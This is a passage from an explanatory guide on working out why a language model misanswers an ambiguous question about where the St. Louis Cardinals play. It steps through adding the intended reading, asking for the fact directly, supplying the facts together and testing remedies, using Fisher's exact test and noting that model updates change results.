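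3. **Add only the intended reading.** With "I mean the baseball team", the same model would typically name Busch Stadium 16 times out of 20. *Fisher's exact test*, which compares two sets of separate runs, gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for a rise from 8 to 16, so the reading was probably part of the problem.
4. **Ask for the fact directly.** "Where do the St. Louis Cardinals play baseball?" has only one reading. If the model often gets it wrong, the remedy is a reliable passage that states where the team plays.
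5. **Supply the reading and every necessary fact together.** If the model still fails, it isn't combining them correctly. It may help to ask it to state the goal and what the goal requires before it answers, to switch on its reasoning mode, or to write out the missing step.
6. **Test the remedy on new runs.** Compare it with the original request and with irrelevant text of the same length, in mixed order.

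The last step may need more than 20 runs. Even if adding the passage raises the number of correct answers from 16 to 20 out of 20, the *p*-value is about 0.11. With 50 runs each with and without the passage, a rise from 40 to 50 correct answers would give a *p*-value of about 0.001.

If the remedy is an instruction for many users, it also needs testing on similar requests where it shouldn't change the answer. An instruction to assume baseball would correct the answer for this fan but make it wrong for the football fan.

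A remedy may also stop working when the company replaces the model. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, 12% to 24% of the questions became reliably easier or harder for the new version, even with identical prompts.
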